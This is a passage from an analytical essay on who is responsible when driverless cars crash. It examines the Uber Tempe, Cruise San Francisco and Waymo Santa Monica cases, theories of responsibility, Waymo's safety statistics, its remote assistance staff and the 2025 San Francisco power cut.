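Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and had to predict her path again from scratch. Uber's engineers had also made no provision for people who cross the road away from a marked crossing. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

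With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than Uber allowed. The software therefore began "action suppression", a one-second pause in which it held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car gave Vasquez no warning when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software could not prevent the collision, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to lessen an impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

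Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television programme. She had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she kept the phone.

Removing the one-second pause from the code would have done little on its own. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Uber limited both how hard the car could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how fast the braking could build up (5 metres per second squared each second). A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once, within both limits, would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. After the crash, Uber let the braking build up four times as fast. Removing the pause and making that change would have reduced the impact speed to about 23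 mph. Faster braking alone would have made almost no difference, because the pause ended only 0.2 seconds before impact.

Recognising Herzberg earlier would have helped much more. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In the simulation, the software classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that better code could have saved her, though Uber ran the test itself, had changed several things at once and knew which crash the software had to prevent.

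A simpler engineering change might have saved Herzberg. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on, in 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a test track with a dummy.

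The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Until autumn 2017 Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year. Uber had no safety department or formal safety plan for its test programme, and the head of operations also did the work of a safety manager.

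Arizona let companies test with an operator on board without applying for permission or explaining how they would keep the operator alert. Pennsylvania's guidance, written after the crash, asks for a second operator or extra training if a company tests above 25 mph. A similar rule in Arizona might have put a colleague beside Vasquez, but Uber could have chosen the extra training instead.

The street's design may also have contributed to the crash. A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to a crossing 380 feet away. Streetsblog USA reported that pedestrians had used this section before. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. Since investigators could not establish how Herzberg reached the central reservation, nobody knows whether rocks would have stopped her.

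Better prediction, Volvo's brakes or an attentive operator would each probably have saved her, so it is more useful to ask what else each change would prevent than which one the crash "really" came from. Rocks protect people at one spot, while better prediction protects pedestrians on every street, but only from that fault. An attentive operator can also catch faults that nobody has discovered yet, which is the main reason to have one in a test car. The best single change for Uber's test programme was therefore probably a change in working practice, even though the code was also bad.

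### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when their traffic light turned green in central San Francisco. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A woman walked into the crossing ahead of them against a red signal, passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the taxi, which hit her too. The taxi then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled.

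Cruise (2024) filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent with a California regulator. The taxi's software had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian, so the failure was different from the one in Tempe. Exponent thought it was impossible to assign the crash a single root cause because the taxi, the Nissan, the woman and the surroundings interacted in complicated ways.

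In a statement quoted by TipRanks, Cruise called the taxi's collision with the woman unavoidable. That may be true of the last moment, but perhaps the taxi could have prevented it by braking earlier. By Exponent's timings, she stood in the next lane for about 1.8 seconds before the Nissan hit her, while the taxi sped up from 15 mph to nearly 18. If the taxi had started braking within half a second of her stopping, at 6 metres per second squared as in the van example, it would have been stationary about 1.6 seconds after she stopped, just before the Nissan hit her. She might still have been thrown against the taxi, but it would not have driven into her.

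But an engineer would have had to think of that rule in advance. It would have to apply only when another vehicle was about to hit the person, because a taxi that stopped whenever someone stood in the next lane would hardly move in a busy city. To apply it, the software would have had to judge in a fraction of a second that the Nissan was not going to stop.

The dragging was much easier to prevent. After a collision, the software estimated the severity and side of the impact, then chose how to stop. According to Cruise, it misclassified this as a side impact and pulled forward. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a scrape with another car, but dangerous when a person is under the wheels. A rule that the car must stay still after any contact with a person until somebody has checked would have prevented the dragging. In November 2023, Cruise recalled its fleet to change how the cars behaved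 after a collision.

A different working practice could have had the same effect. According to Cruise's notes from interviews with its remote assistance staff, one worker recalled seeing and hearing the impact, and another saw the taxi already pulling over. If the taxi had needed their permission to move, they could have refused. A regulator could also have required Cruise to demonstrate, before carrying passengers, what its cars did after hitting someone. A different street layout might have prevented the first collision, but it is hard to think of one that would have stopped the taxi from pulling over.

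Changing the driving software would not have corrected what Cruise did next. According to the report that Cruise filed, by the time the company met regulators on 3 October, more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging, including some of those who gave the briefings. Cruise's representatives planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Journalists saw a shorter video that ended before the taxi hit the woman. Cruise's managers were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the taxi for the first collision.

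California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, complaining that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's staff had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality. Fortune (2024) quoted its conclusion that Cruise misunderstood "what regulatory authorities need to know and when they need to know it". Smart Cities Dive reported that the US Justice Department and the financial regulator had also opened investigations. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

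Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators, and it left the question of the cars' safety to others. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that the report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but none at General Motors. Whoever commissions an investigation can influence its scope, so an assemblage account of a crash can leave out some of the most powerful people and organisations behind it.

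### Santa Monica, January 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* noted that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child.

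Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day. In a statement quoted by Education Week, it said the car had detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

If these figures are right, the software's faster reaction probably spared the child a worse injury, but they also show how much depended on the car's speed before she appeared. For a given strength of braking and distance, the square of the starting speed minus the square of the impact speed is always the same. A car that began braking at the same point, equally hard, would therefore have stopped just before reaching the child if it had been travelling at

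√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

The car would have narrowly missed her if it had been travelling about 1 mph slower. If Waymo's modelled human also started at 17 mph, the same calculation gives √(17² − 14²), or slightly under 10 mph, as the speed from which a driver with ordinary reactions could have stopped in time. Waymo's comparison is evidence that its car reacted better than a person would have in the same position, but a careful person might already have slowed to that speed beside the double-parked cars.

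The most direct change to the code would have been to make the car drive more slowly past parked vehicles near schools at drop-off time. Driving the last 50 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 would have added less than three seconds to the trip. Waymo could also have kept its cars off streets near schools at those hours, as the Austin school district had asked it to do in its area. Stricter enforcement against double parking would have protected the child from human drivers as well, if police had been there that morning.

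*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the NHTSA document that opened the federal investigation, records the circumstances but gives no speeds and reaches no conclusion. NHTSA planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools and what this one did after the impact. The investigation is a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process. The agency may close it or upgrade it to a fuller engineering analysis. The speeds and the comparison with a human driver come from Waymo. To check them, an independent investigator would need the car's data and the model behind the comparison, and should run the model with a range of approach speeds.

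### Gaps, many hands and crumple zones

Even a complete account of a crash's causes does not settle who is responsible for it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly hold someone responsible only if that person knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it. The makers of a machine that learns from experience cannot fully predict what it will do, and its operators cannot always intervene. If it harms someone, there may be nobody who meets both conditions. Society then has to give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility do not cover them.

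The gap looks small in these three crashes. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with dummies that crossed the road away from crossings, and operators told investigators they routinely met pedestrians who did the same. The company therefore knew about a danger that its software did not account for. It could also have fixed the problem earlier, as it did within months of the crash. Anyone designing a car's response to a collision can foresee that somebody might be underneath, even if Cruise may not have foreseen that a Nissan would throw a woman under one of its taxis. Waymo could choose how fast its cars drive past a school.

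Matthias's argument fits better if a network learned its speed near schools from millions of recordings and nobody at the company could have predicted that speed. The managers would still have decided to release a system they could not predict. Whether this makes them responsible for a particular injury depends on how carefully they tested it. If they did everything anyone could reasonably expect and a child was hurt anyway, there might be nobody to blame. This happens with ordinary machines too, such as when a well-maintained brake fails without warning. The law can still require the manufacturer to compensate the child, because compensation does not have to depend on fault.

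Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people each have some knowledge and control. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials. At Uber, one group designed the software to delay braking because they expected the operator to brake. Managers removed the second operator because a new tablet had made the recording job easier. Supervisors seldom checked whether operators followed the rule against phones. Each decision might have been defensible if the others had been different. Together they left Herzberg's safety dependent on one operator, who had supervised the same route 73 times and was watching television.

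Cruise's meetings with regulators are an even clearer case of many hands. More than 100 people knew about the dragging, but nobody told the officials directly. Everyone could expect the video or a colleague to convey the information, so it could go unmentioned without anyone keeping it secret.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when a complex system fails, a human operator who had little control over the failure can take the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447.

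The charging decisions after Herzberg's death seem to fit this pattern. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB's statement of probable cause also begins with her failure to watch the road, and lists Uber's practices, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's oversight as contributing factors. The agency does not assign blame, but a reader could easily mistake that order for a ranking of guilt.

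Still, Vasquez is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone, because she had considerable control over the outcome. She broke a rule she knew, and an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. Her conviction does not seem unjust in itself. If there was an injustice, it was that Uber was treated differently. The NTSB wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and it had already blamed overreliance on automation for the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida. Despite this known weakness, Uber relied on its operators to intervene in emergencies and did little to check on them. It is reasonable to blame both Vasquez for watching television and Uber's managers for making her attention the last defence.

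Driverless taxis have no operator on board, but the danger Elish described remains. The next person to face it could be a remote worker, like the one in Michigan who wrongly told a Waymo taxi that a school bus had no active signals. Such a worker must judge from a few camera images, perhaps in a few seconds, and has no say in how many cars each worker looks after. If a child had been hurt, it would have been tempting to call the crash human error.

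### Whether shared causes let everyone off

Critics of the assemblage view worry that if a whole network of people, machines and institutions causes a crash, nobody in particular has to answer for it. A company could welcome this view, since it can always blame a parked SUV, a distracted operator or a weak regulator. Cruise's managers did something similar when they concentrated on the Nissan. What they told journalists about it was true but gave a misleading picture of what the taxi had done.

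The objection confuses the causes of a crash with the duty to prevent it, and the law treats these separately. How many causes a crash had is a question of fact, while law, contract or custom determines who had a duty to prevent it. That duty need not shrink because other people also contributed. If a swimmer drowns because of a strong current, a missing sign and a sleeping lifeguard, the lifeguard has still failed in a duty, and so has whoever should have put up the sign. The UK applies the same idea to cars by naming a company, the authorised self-driving entity, that must answer for how the vehicle drives.

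The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash shows that finding many causes can still lead to specific tasks. The NTSB made six recommendations to four bodies, including that NHTSA require and evaluate safety reports from companies testing automated cars, that Arizona review applications before testing, and that Uber finish building a safety management system. This made it harder for each body to treat the problem as somebody else's. But the recommendations were not binding, and when the NTSB published them, 20 months after the crash, Arizona still let other companies test as Uber had.

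The law may also explain why the blame for the Tempe crash fell on Vasquez rather than Uber. Arizona had laws about the person in the driver's seat, including a ban on watching video while driving, but almost none about how a company should test an automated car with someone aboard. Prosecutors could therefore judge Vasquez's conduct against clear duties much more easily than Uber's. In the Cruise case, the company had a legal duty to report crashes truthfully, which the authorities could enforce without working out which of 100 employees should have spoken up. Similarly, California's DMV did not need to find a guilty engineer before it banned Waymo from freeways. So the critics are right that people can escape responsibility when causes are spread widely, but this seems to happen mainly where nobody has assigned duties beforehand.

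A penalty for the company may still leave the people who made the decisions untouched, and $500,000 is a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a way to connect a system's behaviour with particular people in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
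- Tracing: its behaviour can be traced to at least one person, in its design or operation, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

A driverless car could satisfy both conditions, because neither requires someone to have a hand on the wheel. A car with an operator might still fail both. In Tempe, tracking failed because the software did not respond in time to a person crossing the road, which is a strong reason to slow down. Tracing also looks weak. Vasquez knew the system's general limits, and various engineers knew their own parts of it, but nobody at Uber had the main job of judging how the braking pause, the disabled Volvo system and the lone operator would work together.

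For the Cruise taxi, tracking failed after the impact, when the software responded to the reason for clearing the road but not to the much stronger reason for staying still. Tracing may have been easier, because Cruise had documents explaining what the pull-over was for and where it was allowed. Investigators could ask the people who had thought about the manoeuvre why it did not require a check for a person underneath. In Santa Monica, investigators would want to know who at Waymo decided how fast the cars should pass double-parked vehicles near a school, and whether that person knew how little time the cars would have to react to a child.

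The theory is useful as a test before a company releases its cars. If nobody can explain what the car does after hitting a person, the company is not ready. But a company could meet the tracing condition on paper by naming an engineer who understands the software but has no power to delay a release. That engineer would become another moral crumple zone. The responsible person should therefore have resources and enough authority to match the blame, as well as an understanding of the software.

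### Evidence that would settle more of the dispute

These three crashes came to public attention because something unusual happened in each, so they are not a representative sample. To compare the views fairly, independent investigators would need a random sample of driverless car crashes. For each crash, they could estimate whether a change in the software, the company's practices, regulation or the street would have been enough to prevent it. They should count only software rules that engineers could reasonably have written beforehand, because almost anyone can write a rule against a crash that has already happened.

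The rules view would gain support if such rules were enough in most cases. The assemblage view would gain support if they were seldom enough by themselves, or if different software faults were repeatedly traced to the same kind of organisation, such as one where nobody had the job of looking at the whole system. Comparing states that review applications to test driverless cars with states that do not could provide evidence on the public institutions view. When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in 2019, no comprehensive study had measured how well the states' rules worked.

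Researchers could test in a similar way whether people escape responsibility when a crash has many causes. They could compare serious crashes in places where the law names a responsible company with those in places where it does not, and record who paid, who lost a job or licence, who was prosecuted and whether anyone fixed the fault. If low-ranking operators took most of the punishment even where a company had clear duties, critics of the assemblage view would have a strong case that assigning duties is not enough. If companies in those places usually paid and changed their practices, having many causes would not prevent companies from being held responsible.

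## How much of a car's safety comes from its surroundings

Investigators can learn from a single crash how a driverless car fails, but not how often. To estimate the rate, researchers divide crashes by miles driven and compare the result with human driving. Waymo does this on its website for the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 183 instead of 1,024), and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

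A supporter of the rules view can take these figures as evidence that good software drives better than people. A supporter of the assemblage view will reply that the software never works alone, because Waymo also chooses and maps the streets, maintains the cars and employs people to respond when the software requests help. Both arguments assume that the safety gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers is real, which needs to be checked first.

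### Checking the record

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little, and gives more weight to the districts where they drive most. If the taxis did half their miles downtown, the human crash rate downtown would count for half the benchmark. Waymo then raises the human figure for injury crashes, because US government researchers estimate that the police never hear about 32 per cent of them. Without this correction, the 82 per cent reduction would shrink to roughly 74 per cent. Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in a paper covering the first 56.7 million miles.

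The latest independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial crashes, while human drivers often did not report quite serious ones. The researchers therefore read the company reports and counted the crashes they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64. According to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, that is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

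Someone else might have judged some of the reports differently, but Waymo would have needed about 203 such crashes to match the human rate, so a few disputed cases cannot explain the gap. The results varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there was little data.

The newness of Waymo's cars explains very little of their low rate of injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, made by the reinsurance company Swiss Re together with Waymo. Claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for people driving the latest generation of cars.

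The evidence still has several weaknesses. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the public mileage figures are annual averages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that freeways, which the IIHS study could not cover, account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. It also noted that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. Waymo answers the last point well, since its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent.

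The choice of human driver matters more. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it does not show how Waymo would compare with the "careful and competent" driver in British law. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths, because it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a driver swerves around a stalled Waymo taxi and hits a cyclist.

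There is strong evidence that Waymo's service has fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on ordinary city streets. The size of the gap is less certain, and none of these studies separates the software's effect on safety from that of the rest of the service.

### The staff who answer the cars' questions

Waymo's figures combine several generations of software and hardware. They also reflect work outside the code, since a mechanic who cleans a sensor or a manager who keeps the cars off a confusing road can lower the crash rate. According to Quartz, analysts cautioned that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance.

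Remote assistance is the part of this work that Waymo has described in most detail. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026, the company explained how a typical request works:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a question. Its own software keeps control.
2. Waymo's system assigns the question to an available worker who is trained for that kind of request.
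3. The worker reviews the scene and answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The car's software checks the advice against current conditions, and can reject it or wait before following it.
5. The worker returns to a general pool, and the next question may come from a different car.

The exchange usually takes a few seconds. Transmission probably accounts for less than half of that, since the median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. About half the staff work in the Philippines. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the problem before anyone answers. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. Staff cannot drive the cars remotely, although Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, which it said it had never used outside training.

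Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, so each hour a worker was on duty corresponded to about 340 miles of driving. With so few staff, people are clearly not steering the cars in secret. But the ratio does not show how much the cars depend on the staff, because one correct answer from a worker may prevent a serious mistake.

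To measure that dependence, a researcher would need to know how often an answer from remote staff changes what a car does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the senator asked refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests was not material because the cars resolve most of them alone. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but Waymo also withheld the proportion that changed a car's plan.

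The check in step 4 can fail too, as it did when the Austin taxi accepted a false answer and passed a school bus. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks regulators should judge whether the car and the remote assistant together are acceptably safe (*Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, 2026).

Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck should remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. A single vehicle that stops and waits may endanger nobody, but several hundred doing so in the same part of a city could.

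### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the answer.

In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume, and the staff fell behind. Cars stood at dark junctions and added to the traffic. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Over 96 per cent of these ended when the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a queue of traffic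 ahead.

*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of a city hearing, says that over 1,500 taxis stalled, though that figure seems to count stops, not cars. The summary also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and that Waymo would not tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes that evening, another got in the way of a fire crew, and one bus or tram lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledged that the effects of the cars are hard to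 separate from those of the power cut.

None of these delays would appear in Waymo's crash statistics, even if a patient had died in the ambulance that the taxi blocked or while waiting for it.

A request that is harmless from one car can become a citywide problem when many cars make it at once. In an invented example, the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 30, so nearly every car gets a prompt reply. If a power cut raises the number to 50, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. Testers could approve each car's behaviour and still miss this danger to the city, because the delay arises from the fleet, the staff and the electricity supply together.

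Smith pointed out that some stalled taxis were also blocking other taxis, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the company's system handles each car independently. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, although Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests in its filing. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

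Part of the repair, however, was to give the software more information. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer confirmation requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals alerts its staff. The company said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) that it had introduced the requests out of caution early in its deployment and was adapting them to its current scale. Its cars had still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A supporter of the rules view can reasonably say that the original rule was too cautious and that a better one will prevent most of the delays. But somebody still has to know that the power is out, and the unchanged rule became dangerous because the fleet had grown.

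KQED reported that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026 and blocked it for hours. The city wants the state to require driverless car companies to have emergency plans, with stricter demands on larger fleets, and to test those plans with local agencies.

### Whether people or cars should adapt

Cities have changed their streets for new vehicles before, along with how they expect people to behave on them. *Fighting Traffic* (2008), by the historian Peter Norton, describes how American streets became places mainly for cars. In the early twentieth century, pedestrians crossed where they liked and children played in the road. When cars began to kill large numbers of them, many people blamed the drivers. In 1923, more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device that limited its speed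 to 25 mph. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against it, and the voters rejected it.

Car industry groups then promoted the idea that pedestrians were responsible for the deaths. "Jay" was an insult for a country person who did not know how to behave in a city, and "jaywalker" extended it to people who crossed the road in the wrong place. Safety campaigners taught children to keep out of the road, and the industry supplied newspapers with accident reports that tended to blame pedestrians. Los Angeles adopted a traffic code in 1925 that restricted where people could cross, and other cities copied it.

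The Cincinnati petitioners wanted a safety rule built into cars. Their device was crude, but an engineer could have made one. They lost because car sellers had more influence, and pedestrians had to follow the new rules instead. Ganesh refers to this history when comparing jaywalking laws with requests to be considerate towards driverless cars.

Current proposals to make roads readable to machines differ in what they require of people. In 2011, the European safety organisations EuroRAP and Euro NCAP called for "roads that cars can read", with clear and consistent signs and markings. The US federal manual on road signs and markings added a section on automated vehicles in 2023. Wider lane lines cost money, but they also help elderly drivers on wet nights. By contrast, the bicycle maker Trek and the software company Tome announced work in 2018 on technology that would let bicycles signal their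 presence to cars. It might save lives, but if carmakers came to rely on it, cyclists without the equipment would be in more danger. Cities can judge such proposals by asking whether they would make a person who does nothing new safer or less safe.

Cities can also change streets to protect people from all kinds of cars. Hoboken, a New Jersey city of about 60,000 people, reported no traffic deaths from early 2017 to early 2024. It used posts, bicycle racks and wider pavements to keep parked cars away from crossings, gave pedestrians a head start at traffic lights, and lowered speed limits. In the van example, such a design would remove the van for both human drivers and the taxi.

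Traffic deaths are rare in a city of Hoboken's size, so luck may have contributed to its seven years without one. If the city had previously averaged one death every two years, it would still have had about a 3 per cent chance of going seven years without one. With an average of one every four years, the chance would be 17 per cent. The official count is encouraging, but injuries are much more common than deaths, so the city's injury figures are a better test of whether the new designs work.

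Helsinki is more than ten times as large, and its city government reported no traffic deaths in the twelve months to July 2025. A single year at zero involves some luck, but luck can't explain the decline from about 30 deaths a year in the late 1980s. Officials credit lower speed limits (30 km/h on more than half the streets), street design, cameras and good public transport. Cars and emergency medicine also improved over those decades, so these measures don't explain the whole decline. Both cities achieved their results without relying on driverless cars.

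### Who bears the remaining risk

Even if fewer people are hurt overall, who gets hurt can change, which is why the draft British principles forbid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. Waymo's figures allow a partial check because they compare the number of injury crashes of each type with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
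|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Pedestrians account for about 9 per cent of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts and 4 per cent of Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types for all the companies that report to the federal regulator, explains that a type makes up a smaller share of crashes if its rate falls by more than the total. On this evidence, Waymo has not made its passengers safer at the expense of people on foot. Rear-end crashes fell by less than the others, so their share rose from about 17 per cent to 48 per cent, but Waymo still has about half as many as the benchmark predicts.

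A group has a stronger complaint if its own risk rises. The risk might have risen for workers behind the cones on a closed freeway, where Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed, and for people waiting for an ambulance during a power cut. The table covers neither group, and it groups all pedestrians together. Seven pedestrian crashes are too few to show whether children or wheelchair users have benefited as much as other people. Researchers would need to know how often the cars encounter each group, and could learn more from near misses than from a handful of injuries.

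### Separating the software from the street

Waymo's cars and human drivers use the same streets, pass the same parked vans and obey the same signals. Supporters of the rules view can therefore argue that these surroundings alone cannot explain why Waymo has fewer crashes. The results for each city support this argument.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
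| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 |

The human crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's is only slightly higher. If Waymo's safety came mainly from easy streets, its rate should rise much more where people crash more. Some of the variation in the human figures may come from differences in how police record injuries. Still, whatever keeps Waymo's rate low seems to work in very different places, so the company probably brings it to each city.

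The software is only one part of Waymo's service, which also includes sensors, maps, maintenance procedures and remote staff that human drivers do not have in the same form. The comparison with human drivers therefore shows that the service as a whole makes a difference to safety. Part of that difference is very likely due to software that never gets drunk or looks away, but the comparison does not show how large that part is.

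The share of a car's safety that comes from its surroundings may not be a single number, because how much good software helps depends on the street. The invented figures below are pedestrian injuries per 100 million passes through a crossing.

| | Parked cars beside the crossing | Crossing kept clear |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 6 |
| Driverless cars | 2 | 1.5 |

Replacing human drivers prevents eight injuries on the cluttered street but only four and a half on the clear one. Clearing the street prevents four injuries if people are driving and half an injury if the cars are driverless. The eight and the four can't be added together, because they total twelve and there were only ten injuries to prevent. A city choosing between the two measures needs to know how many injuries each would prevent under its existing conditions.

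Researchers could estimate how much each part of the service contributes to safety by changing one part at a time. A company could replay recorded requests for remote assistance in simulation, giving the cars the original answer, a late answer, a wrong answer and no answer. It could run the same software with an up-to-date map and with one from six months earlier, with trained drivers in the cars as a precaution. When a city clears parked cars from some crossings, researchers could count near misses there before and after, for human drivers and driverless cars, and compare the results with those from unchanged crossings. To test the software, a company could install a new version on half its cars and leave the maps, streets and staff as they were.

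Injury crashes are too rare for most of these tests. At Waymo's current injury-crash rate, two versions of the software would each have to drive roughly 500 million miles before researchers could detect a 20 per cent difference between them with reasonable confidence. Researchers would therefore have to rely on simulation and near misses, and would need evidence that these predict real injuries. They would also need to know how often remote staff intervene, which all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey.
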